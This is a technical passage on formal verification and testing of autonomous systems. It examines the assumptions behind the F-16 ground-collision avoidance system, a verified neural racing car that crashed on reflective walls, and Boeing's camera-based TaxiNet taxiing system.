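The guarantee doesn't cover a stationary van, because the invariant set excludes speeds below a minimum. The test in Victorville required a full stop just before the left turn, so the proof doesn't cover the first moments after that stop. It doesn't cover stopping either, because it assumes that the obstacle-avoidance program releases the brakes while the van is still moving. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the program should violate this condition and stop the van, and the guarantee then lapses until the van is moving fast enough again. A straight stretch after every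 stop would let the van gain speed before it had to steer, but the published conditions don't require one.

Mitra and colleagues recommend that designers write down everything a component's surroundings might do and then analyze the component under all of those behaviors. They warn that finding a suitable invariant takes creativity and insight into the system. Once someone has proposed an invariant, an engineer can check it fairly mechanically.

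### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

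The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a presentation by the NASA manager of the project, describes how it works:

1. The aircraft's existing sensors supply its position and motion.
2. The software selects stored elevation points from an area around the predicted flight path. It divides the area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which produces a two-dimensional profile of the terrain.
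3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction starts with a short delay, continues with a roll to wings level and a 5-g pull-up, and ends with a straight climb. It takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile, again and again. At the instant when the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery.

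The autopilot continues the pull-up until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and Fabara notes that the pilot can end the recovery at any time.

Keeping the highest point in each band is cautious, because it treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead. As a result, the system occasionally pulls up unnecessarily. The designers took this drawback seriously, and Skoog lists their priorities as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot's mission, and preventing collisions, in that order. Unnecessary interventions can also lead to deaths indirectly. According to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pilots of small civil aircraft often ignore or switch off terrain warnings that sound too often.

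### What the recovery assumes

The comparison in step 4 protects the aircraft only if the predicted path and the terrain profile are close to reality, which depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail | What the design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stored elevations are accurate | A ridge is higher than the data show | Height margin |
| Position and altitude are accurate | The navigation system drifts | Height margin, integrity checks |
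| The aircraft responds as predicted | A heavy load weakens the pull-up | A model of mass, configuration and thrust |
| The stored data include every obstacle | Someone has built a new mast | Only the height margin, as the system adds no sensor |
| The pilot does not work against the recovery | A disoriented pilot pushes the stick the wrong way | Depends on how much authority the pilot keeps |

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 100 m of height every second. If the delay and the roll take one second, the aircraft loses 100 m before the pull-up begins. A 5-g pull-up leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upward, since gravity offsets the rest. The aircraft then follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 m and loses another 137 m before it is level. The recovery needs about 237 m in total.

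Suppose the altitude reading is 20 m too high and the ground is 15 m higher than the stored data show. The aircraft then has 35 m less height than the software calculates. If it also pulls only 4 g, the pull-up takes about 45 m more height than predicted. A margin of 50 m would cover either the two data errors or the weak pull-up, but not both. A margin of 80 m would just cover both, but in this dive the recovery would begin 0.3 seconds sooner than with 50 m, and a pilot flying low on purpose would experience more unnecessary pull-ups.

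An engineer choosing the margin therefore needs to know how large each error is. The first objective of the flight tests that Skoog describes was to measure separately how much the navigation system, the terrain data and the autopilot's precision contributed to the total error. The testers measured safety as available reaction time, the time between the start of a recovery and the moment when starting would be too late. They preferred time to distance because it accounts for differences in speed and dive angle. They simulated every run beforehand, flew the first ones with at least four seconds to spare, and then reduced that time in steps, never going below 1.5 seconds.

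The terrain data also has to stay correct after the tests, and LeClair and colleagues list proper management of the digital database among the conditions for certifying a civil version. Their team tested such a system on 53 flights in a light aircraft. It avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. Certified civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they need to begin a recovery earlier than a fighter does. The team found that choosing among several escape routes, such as turning away instead of only climbing, may partly make up for the weaker maneuvering.

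### When it cannot help, and whom it has saved

Auto GCAS's first priority is to do no harm, so it maneuvers the aircraft only when there is reasonable certainty that the maneuver will not make the situation worse. Integrity checks are part of both the decision to recover and the recovery itself. If the checks show that the data are unreliable, the aircraft has no automatic protection until the problem is resolved. The system also cannot save an aircraft that no longer has the height, speed or thrust to recover. It does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, but the Air Force has developed a companion system that does.

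During development, it was difficult to decide how much authority the pilot should have. The early test team let the pilot override the system at all times, because pilots insisted on having the final say. In an interview quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, Skoog said that testing changed the team's view, because "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below its minimum height. The assumption about the pilot is hard to guarantee, since the system exists for moments when the pilot is confused or unconscious.

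The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Official totals have since risen. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) at one point counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2012 the Air Force projected that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than projected.

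Counting an event as a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. This judgment is easiest to accept when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over Nevada, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, though even then both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. A count of saves is not enough to confirm this figure, which would also require knowing how many aircraft with the system still hit the ground, and why each one did.

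### An assumption found late and one built in

Alice's assumption was much easier to check than the F-16's. The segment lengths, turn angles and speeds were all in the van's computers, and a short program could have rejected any path that the van was unable to follow. No one wrote that program because the condition had never been formulated. No program on board an F-16 can establish that a mountain is as high as the stored data show. The engineers could still handle this assumption because they had listed it, measured the typical error and added a height margin to cover it. Such a margin helps only with errors no larger than expected, so it does little about a 100 m mast that is missing from the data.

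The evidence for the two systems also differs. Alice's proof gives an abstract guarantee for every path that meets its conditions, but its support beyond the mathematics comes from simulation. The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from real flights. Test pilots flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the program that ended in 2010, and the system has also recorded saves in service.

The two vehicles also responded differently when an assumption failed. Alice's obstacle-avoidance program detected that the van had left its path, but the program's response made the van less able to return to it. When the F-16's integrity checks fail, the system does not intervene, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without it. Not intervening is a reasonable default for a backup system when a capable pilot is in the cockpit, but it does not help a pilot who is unconscious in a dive. Alice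 could not rely on the same default because it had no driver to take over.

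## Sensors: a verified racing car and reflective walls

A height margin protects the F-16 because most errors in its terrain data are small. A laser range sensor's errors are also usually small, but when a beam strikes a shiny surface at the wrong angle, the sensor can register a nearby wall as open space. In October 2019, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proved that neural networks could steer a model racing car around a corner without coming close to the walls. When they tested the networks in a real hallway, some of the verified ones crashed the car (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019, *Case Study*).

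A revised version, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), appeared at a conference the following April with some different results. Its funding statement names the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists it among the Assured Autonomy program's publications.

### The car and its two models

The car is a tenth of full size. It can reach 40 mph (64 km/h), but the team ran it at a constant throttle that gives about 2.4 m/s. It senses its surroundings only through LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each one hits. A full scan has 1,081 rays over 270 degrees. A neural network takes in the distances ten times a second and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side.

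The team trained twelve networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each step without a crash earned a positive reward, and a crash subtracted 100 points. The team trained six networks with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a more stable successor. In each group of six, three networks had two layers of 64 neurons and three had two layers of 128. All twelve used only 21 of the rays.

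The proof needed a model of how the car moves and a model of what it senses. For the motion, the team used the bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. With position (x, y), speed v, heading θ and steering angle δ, and with the team's measured constants filled in, the rates of change are

x′ = v·cos θ

y′ = v·sin θ

v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)

θ′ = v·tan δ / 0.45.

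The last equation implies that the car's minimum turning radius is about 1.7 m. The hallway is only 1.5 m wide, so the car cannot make up for turning too late by steering harder.

The observation model converts the car's position and heading into LiDAR readings. If a wall is at distance d, and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall, the reading is

y = d / cos φ.

In the middle of the hallway, d is 0.75 m, so a ray at 60 degrees reads 1.5 m. The team cut readings off at 5 m because its sensor was unreliable beyond that. Apart from the cutoff, every ray in the model returns the true distance to a wall, with no noise or missing rays.

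### How Verisig follows the car

The property to prove was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, stays more than 0.3 m from every wall for 7 seconds. That is long enough for it to reach top speed, turn right and get roughly to the middle of the next hallway.

Each steering command changes what the sensor reads next, so a proof about the network alone would not establish this property. Closed-loop verification starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes every scan the car could receive, every command the network could then give, and every state the car could be in 0.1 seconds later. Seventy such steps cover 7 seconds. If none of the computed states is within 0.3 m of a wall, the property holds for every permitted starting state.

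The team used a tool called Verisig, which relies on a property of the networks' neurons. Each neuron computes tanh(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The function g(t) = tanh(z·t) is 0 at t = 0, equals the neuron's output at t = 1, and satisfies

dg/dt = z·(1 − g²).

The tool can therefore replace the neuron with this differential equation and run it for one unit of artificial time. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to turn a whole network into a hybrid system, which switches between a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. The car and its LiDAR also form a hybrid system, so an existing program, Flow*, can analyze them together with the network.

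Flow* represents sets of states with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For inputs between 0 and 0.1, for example, eˣ equals 1 + x plus an error between 0 and 0.006. The computed set always contains every state that the modeled car can reach, plus some that it cannot. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the set grew too large. To keep it small, the team divided the 20 cm starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and analyzed each separately. Where that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

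Most of the difficulty came from the LiDAR model. In the middle of the hallway, a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.3 m and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.8 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading produces half a meter of uncertainty in the reading. If, because of this uncertainty, a ray could hit more than one wall, the tool has to follow each possibility, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rays. The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time.

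Verisig could handle at most about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 rays. With 41 rays, it handled one small network, though 2 of the 100 pieces of the starting range were unfinished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays it failed. Of the twelve networks with 21 rays, Verisig verified seven in the 2019 version and ten in the 2020 version.

### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. Ivanov and colleagues first compared scans from a stationary car with the model's predictions, and they report that more than 90% of the non-reflected rays were within 5 cm of their predicted values. This check left out the reflected rays, which the model gets badly wrong.

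Each controller then made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the surfaces uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 m clearance in the proof.

| Controller | Verified in 2019 version | Verified in 2020 version | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 0 |
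| DDPG 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | No | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | No | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | No | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | No | No | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 (5 in 2020 version) |
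| TD3 128, no. 3 | No | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 (72 in 2020 version) |

Uncovering the surfaces reduced the share of safe runs from 91% to 63% in the 2019 version and to 60% in the 2020 version. Verified controllers also had fewer safe runs. In the 2019 version, the seven verified controllers went from 64 safe runs out of 70 to 47, and the five unverified ones from 45 out of 50 to 29. In the 2020 version, the ten verified controllers went from 90 out of 100 to 64, and the two unverified ones from 19 out of 20 to 8.

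The clearest case is the first DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer, which both versions list as verified. It completed nine of its ten runs with the reflective surfaces covered and none with them uncovered.

The crashes came from LiDAR failures on shiny surfaces. When a ray does not return, the sensor registers nothing in that direction, so a wall 0.75 m away reads as 5 m of open space. In the simulation where the networks were trained, a long reading always meant a clear path, so a few missing rays near the corner could look like the entrance to the next hallway. The scans that Ivanov and colleagues show from the crashes have such gaps.

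These results don't contradict the proof, because the contract assumed that every ray returns the true distance. That assumption was false in the uncovered hallway, so the controller satisfied its contract vacuously even though it hit the wall in all ten runs. The assumption was not strictly true in the covered hallway either, because even good rays were off by a few centimeters and some faults remained. The cars usually got through anyway, because exact readings were sufficient for safety but not necessary.

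### What the proof predicted

Ivanov and colleagues write that in conditions similar to the model, verification was "strongly correlated with safe behavior". The covered runs support a weaker conclusion. By the 2019 count, 91% of the verified controllers' runs were safe, compared with 90% of the unverified controllers' runs. The model was evidently accurate enough for networks trained on it to drive a real car, but controllers with a finished proof did not drive visibly better than those without one. A failed proof was not evidence of danger either, because the tool had sometimes run out of time.

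The training algorithm was a much better predictor of which controllers would stay safe despite reflections. With the surfaces covered, the DDPG controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the TD3 controllers in 55. With the surfaces uncovered, the DDPG controllers were safe in 22 runs and the TD3 controllers in 54 (50 in the 2020 version).

The effort needed to verify a controller may also have given some information about its safety in the uncovered runs that the verdict "verified" did not. A network that needs smaller pieces of the starting range tends to be more sensitive to its inputs. In the 2019 version, the two verified controllers that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20 uncovered runs, while the five verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50. The pattern is weaker in the 2020 version, where the corresponding figures are 12 of 30 and 52 of 70.

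The evidence is limited to ten runs per controller, all in one hallway. If nine of ten runs are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 56% to nearly 100%. A fall from nine safe runs to five could be luck, but a fall to zero almost certainly isn't. Comparisons between groups are also less reliable than the run counts suggest, because ten runs of one network are not ten independent tests of verification. The 2020 version has only two unverified controllers, one with eight safe uncovered runs and one with none, so their average means very little.

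### Adding the missing rays to the model

The difference between how a system performs in simulation and in reality is known as the sim-to-real gap. Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce part of it by removing five random rays from the simulated scans near the turn:

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five missing rays | Safe in the uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
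| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulation separates the fragile controllers from the sturdier ones. It would have been an easy way to find the problem before the car drove if someone had thought of reflections, but the team chose the pattern of missing rays after seeing the crashes. The team also tried to train a controller that could tolerate the missing rays, and failed with both algorithms.

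Working under the same DARPA contract, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022). They trained six new controllers on the ideal LiDAR model with slight noise. They then simulated 50,000 runs of each controller under each of three conditions: with that model, with five rays missing throughout the run, and with a LiDAR model that a neural network had learned from the earlier study's real scans. For each set of runs, they estimated the margin that no more than 10% of runs should fall below, where the margin is how far the car's clearance exceeded or fell short of the required distance.

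On the ideal model, all six controllers had between 4 and 9 cm to spare. With missing rays they fell short by 3 to 16 cm, and with the learned model by 5 to 12 cm. The controller with the most to spare on the ideal model had the largest shortfall on the learned model, so choosing by the ideal model would have selected the worst controller for a real sensor. The controller with the smallest shortfall on the learned model ranked fifth of six on the ideal model.

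Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the risk in the real system is at most the risk in the model plus Δ, where Δ measures how far the two systems' paths can drift apart. When they applied it to the step from the missing-ray model to the learned one, this general bound allowed shortfalls of 0.8 to 2.0 m at the same 10% level. That is too loose to establish safety in a hallway 1.5 m wide, but the bound did correctly identify the two best controllers.

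### A proof that includes the reflections

Simulation can show that a controller is fragile, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried to restore it by verifying the car with a noisy sensor. They kept the ideal LiDAR model and added a second network, trained on 115 recorded runs from the 2019 experiments. This network uses the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan to predict which rays the hallway will reflect, and the model sets those readings to the maximum range. They also gave the car a denoiser, a small network meant to clean up a noisy scan before it reaches the controller.

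With both additions, Verisig proved that the car takes the turn without crashing from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range. The proof required 8,236 pieces averaging about three hours each, or nearly three years if run one after another.

The result covers one controller, TD3 64 no. 2, which had already been safe in nine of its ten uncovered runs. Waite and colleagues did not verify the controller that had gone from nine safe runs to none, or drive the real car with the denoiser. They say the original study verified all twelve controllers, but both versions of that study list some that Verisig could not verify.

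The new proof assumes that the noise model correctly predicts which rays go missing. The team had so few recordings that it trained the model on all of them and kept none for testing. The version used in the proof predicted 87% of whole scans correctly on that same data. The team also simulated all twelve controllers with the noise model and no denoiser, and compared the results with the real runs. For TD3 64 no. 2, 92% of simulated runs were safe, against 90% of real ones. For DDPG 128 no. 2, the figures were 88% and 40%, so for that controller the model did not capture most of what caused the crashes.

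### Bounds with a stated confidence

Newer work measures the errors in the perception system's estimates and proves safety for all errors up to a limit, rather than trying to predict each lost ray. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, set the limit with conformal prediction, which needs no model of the errors. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 1,000 errors, sorts them and takes the 951st smallest as the limit. A new error then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit, provided that it arises under the same conditions as the first 1,000.

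For the racing car, the errors are concentrated near the corner. A single limit for the whole hallway would be needlessly strict on the straight parts, so Geng and colleagues divide it into as many as nine regions with separate limits and pass these limits to Verisig. In their best result for clearance, the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or 5 seconds, with 95% confidence. In a test on 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the limits 97.4% of the time.

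This guarantee is weaker than the one from 2019 because it allows a 5% chance of failure, covers two seconds less, and would not meet the original requirement of 0.3 m. The controller is also a simple rule that steers fully left or fully right, and only the perception system uses a neural network. In return, real data could support the sensing assumption. But all 4,000 runs behind this result were simulated, so the limits would need new measurements before they applied to an actual hallway.

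Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use error limits while the vehicle is driving. For each reading, their software works out which situations could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. In simulations of camera-based cruise control, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations. They attribute the other 12 to perception errors outside the learned limits. With LiDAR, the same method would treat a 5 m reading as a possible reflective wall. But a car that did this for every long reading could hardly drive down a hallway, so the method would need a way to tell which long readings to doubt.

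Researchers have also relaxed the limits on time and distance. The 2019 study suggested splitting the track so that no single proof had to cover a long drive. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for a simulated racing car with 21 rays, treating each segment of the track as a separate scenario. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a neural controller for avoiding other cars on a highway prevents collisions however long the trip lasts.

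Reflections are only one way for a range sensor to fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogs faults in cameras and LiDAR and supplies software for injecting them into sensor data. The faults include light detectors that lose sensitivity, worn rotating parts, and connectors loosened by vibration. Error limits measured with a fault-free sensor do not cover any of these. Engineers could extend the measurements by injecting faults, but the resulting confidence level would depend on how often they injected each fault, and they would need field records to know whether those rates were realistic.

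## Light and weather: Boeing's camera-guided taxiing system

The team behind the racing car could write down what a working LiDAR returns, because the distance along a ray to a flat wall follows from geometry. No comparable formula gives the pixels of a camera image. The same stretch of runway looks different at 8 am and 4 pm, under cloud and in sunshine, and with or without the aircraft's shadow across it. Boeing built an experimental taxiing system that steers by camera images, and several groups have used it to study what a safety argument can be based on when nobody can model the sensor.

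### A network without a specification

TaxiNet, the neural network in this system, came out of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. It uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline). A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

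Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Such a requirement is easy to write for the whole aircraft but hard for the network, which receives only a picture of 360 × 200 colored pixels, or 216,000 numbers. To require the output "2 m left" whenever the aircraft is 2 m left of the line, a formal specification would have to define which combinations of those numbers are pictures taken from that position, in any light and weather, with or without skid marks on the pavement. That definition could replace the network, because it would be enough to work out the aircraft's position from a picture.

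Engineers therefore train the network on labeled pictures, which give the right answer only for those pictures. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that one version of TaxiNet was wrong by an average of 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on 11,108 test images from Boeing. The 1.2 m error is uncomfortably close to the permitted 1.5 m, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft would stray, because the controller can correct for a bad estimate after the next good one.

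### Searching a simulator for failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, went looking for conditions in which the aircraft does stray. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures in systems with learned components, and Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program lists the features of a scene and how likely each value is. The operating domain then becomes a short text from which a computer can draw test cases:

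| Feature | Values in the program |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, all equally likely |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of cases, otherwise 25–100% |
| Distance along the runway | Up to 2,000 m |
| Sideways offset | Up to 8 m left or right |
| Heading | Up to 30 degrees left or right |

For each test case, the flight simulator X-Plane generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds. Because a run could start 8 m off the centerline, Fremont and colleagues relaxed Boeing's requirement so that the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there until the end of the run.

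Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers on the team which images it had used for training, so they began without knowing where the gaps in the training data were. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

Plotting the results against each feature revealed several causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and the painted markings disappear. On clear afternoons, performance rose and fell from hour to hour, which was harder to explain because the pictures were bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. When they repeated the test with X-Plane's shadows switched off, the fluctuations vanished.

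In reruns of the failed cases, the controller received the true position instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. These failures therefore all came from the network, not the controller.

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions on images drawn from the Scenic program, using as many images as Boeing had:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
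|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random samples of the domain | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but it did not solve the problem at the crossing. Even the last version typically strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, adding pictures of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate to 73%, while adding ordinary pictures raised it to 85%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

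These percentages apply only to the scenes the Scenic program can generate, which show one simulated runway in daylight, without snow. The program has a lower limit of 25% on rain because X-Plane did not seem to draw any rain below that level, so a shortcoming of the simulator became part of the operating domain. The shadow finding probably holds outside the simulator, since real aircraft cast shadows too, but these tests cannot reveal a failure that depends on something X-Plane does not draw.

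A search can't prove safety within its domain either. If all 4,000 runs had succeeded, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,300 fails, and only for cases drawn with the program's probabilities. But the program does list its assumptions explicitly, so an airport operator who knows nothing about neural networks can notice that snow is missing.

### Working out which errors matter

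Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, left out the camera and the network and analysed only the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves. They let the network's estimates take any value and worked out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. Those sequences define the weakest assumption on the network. Satisfying it is enough to keep the modelled aircraft safe, and a network that violates it can lead to an error.

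Their smallest model divides the taxiway into three strips, with the center strip reaching 2.7 m to either side of the line. It also has three headings: left, straight and right. An error means going more than 8 m from the line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. If −1 stands for left, 0 for center or straight, and 1 for right, their rules for position p, heading h and steering command u come down to

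h′ = h + u

p′ = p + h′,

with an error whenever a result falls outside the range from −1 to 1. The controller adds the estimated position and heading. It steers right if the sum is negative, left if it is positive, and straight ahead if it is zero.

An aircraft that starts in the center and points straight ahead can reach seven states:

| True position and heading | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
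|---|---|---|---|
| Center, straight | Left, heading left | Center, straight | Right, heading right |
| Center, heading left | Error | Left, heading left | Center, straight |
| Center, heading right | Center, straight | Right, heading right | Error |
| Left, straight | Error | Left, straight | Center, heading right |
| Right, straight | Center, heading left | Right, straight | Error |
| Left, heading left | Error | Error | Left, straight |
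| Right, heading right | Right, straight | Error | Error |

In the last row, the aircraft is on the right and heading right, so only a left turn can keep it safe. The controller turns left after three of the nine possible estimates: "center, heading right", "right, straight" and "right, heading right". The first two are wrong but harmless, because they still lead to a left turn. The result is a requirement for the network that is testable on labeled pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

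The algorithm obtains these results automatically:

1. Combine the controller and the movement model, and add an error state. Before going further, check that perfect estimates never lead to it.
2. Hide every quantity that the assumption is not allowed to mention.
3. Work backward from the error state to the last estimate that could still have prevented the error, and mark that estimate as unsafe.
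4. Merge the states that the remaining quantities cannot tell apart. If a sequence of estimates might have led to an error, treat the whole sequence as unsafe.
5. Leave sequences that can never occur unrestricted, and delete the error state. What remains is the weakest assumption.

The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 strips instead of three, the combined model has 92,709 states, and the algorithm reduced it to an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds on a laptop.

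### A monitor that relies on dead reckoning

An assumption can also run on the aircraft as a monitor that stops the system when an estimate is unsafe. The one in the table above refers to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft relies on TaxiNet to estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues generated a second assumption that uses only the network's estimates.

Estimates alone are enough, even though every one of them could be wrong, because the monitor uses them only to determine which commands the aircraft received. In the model, each estimate leads to a known command and each command to a known movement, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands since then. Navigators call this dead reckoning. The monitor for the small model has seven states, one for each row of the table.

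The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor having the right starting point and on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts, but no longer on the network. Suppose the aircraft starts in the left strip, pointing straight ahead, but the monitor starts from "center, straight". TaxiNet estimates "center, heading right", and the controller turns left. That turn would be harmless from the center, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A crosswind or a slipping nose wheel could cause the same mismatch later in the run.

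Engineers could add such disturbances to the model. The monitor would then have to track every position the aircraft might be in and reject any estimate that is unsafe for at least one of them, so with enough uncertainty it would reject every estimate.

Even in the undisturbed model, the monitor would interrupt a great deal. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the 11,108 images to measure how often the network gives each estimate:

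| True value | Estimated left | Estimated center or straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position left | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Position center | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Position right | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Heading left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Heading straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Heading right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The model treats errors in position and heading as independent. Under that assumption, a perfectly centered aircraft gets a command to turn right 29% of the time. It is then on the right and heading right, where 26% of estimates are unsafe, so the monitor has about an 8% chance of stopping the aircraft within the first two estimates. When the aircraft is on the left and heading left, only 3% of estimates are unsafe. The closed-loop study found the same imbalance and suggested the camera's position as a possible cause.

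A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes in such models, confirmed that the monitored system never reaches an error. It also showed that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer; a more accurate network only delays the alarm.

### Whether the probabilities transfer

In the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a similar table, with five strips, to calculate the probability that an unmonitored aircraft leaves the taxiway. They explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will record in service and that there is no distribution shift.

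An added guard inspects values inside the network. If their pattern resembles those that accompanied large errors in the past, the system discards the picture and takes another. The guard passed 82.1% of the test images. On those, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and that of correct positions from 62% to 66%. The published model allows ten failed pictures in a row before the system stops retrying. If each picture fails independently with a probability of 17.9%, the probability of ten consecutive failures is about one in 30 million.

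But pictures taken moments apart are not independent, because a shadow or early-morning light that spoils one will still be there for the next. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway has the same problem. The model draws a fresh error at every step, while a real cause of error may persist for many steps and push the aircraft the same way each time.

The assumption of no distribution shift turned out to matter a great deal. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, which also analyzes a simulated racing car, split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps, for an aircraft that very probably starts centered and straight:

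| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

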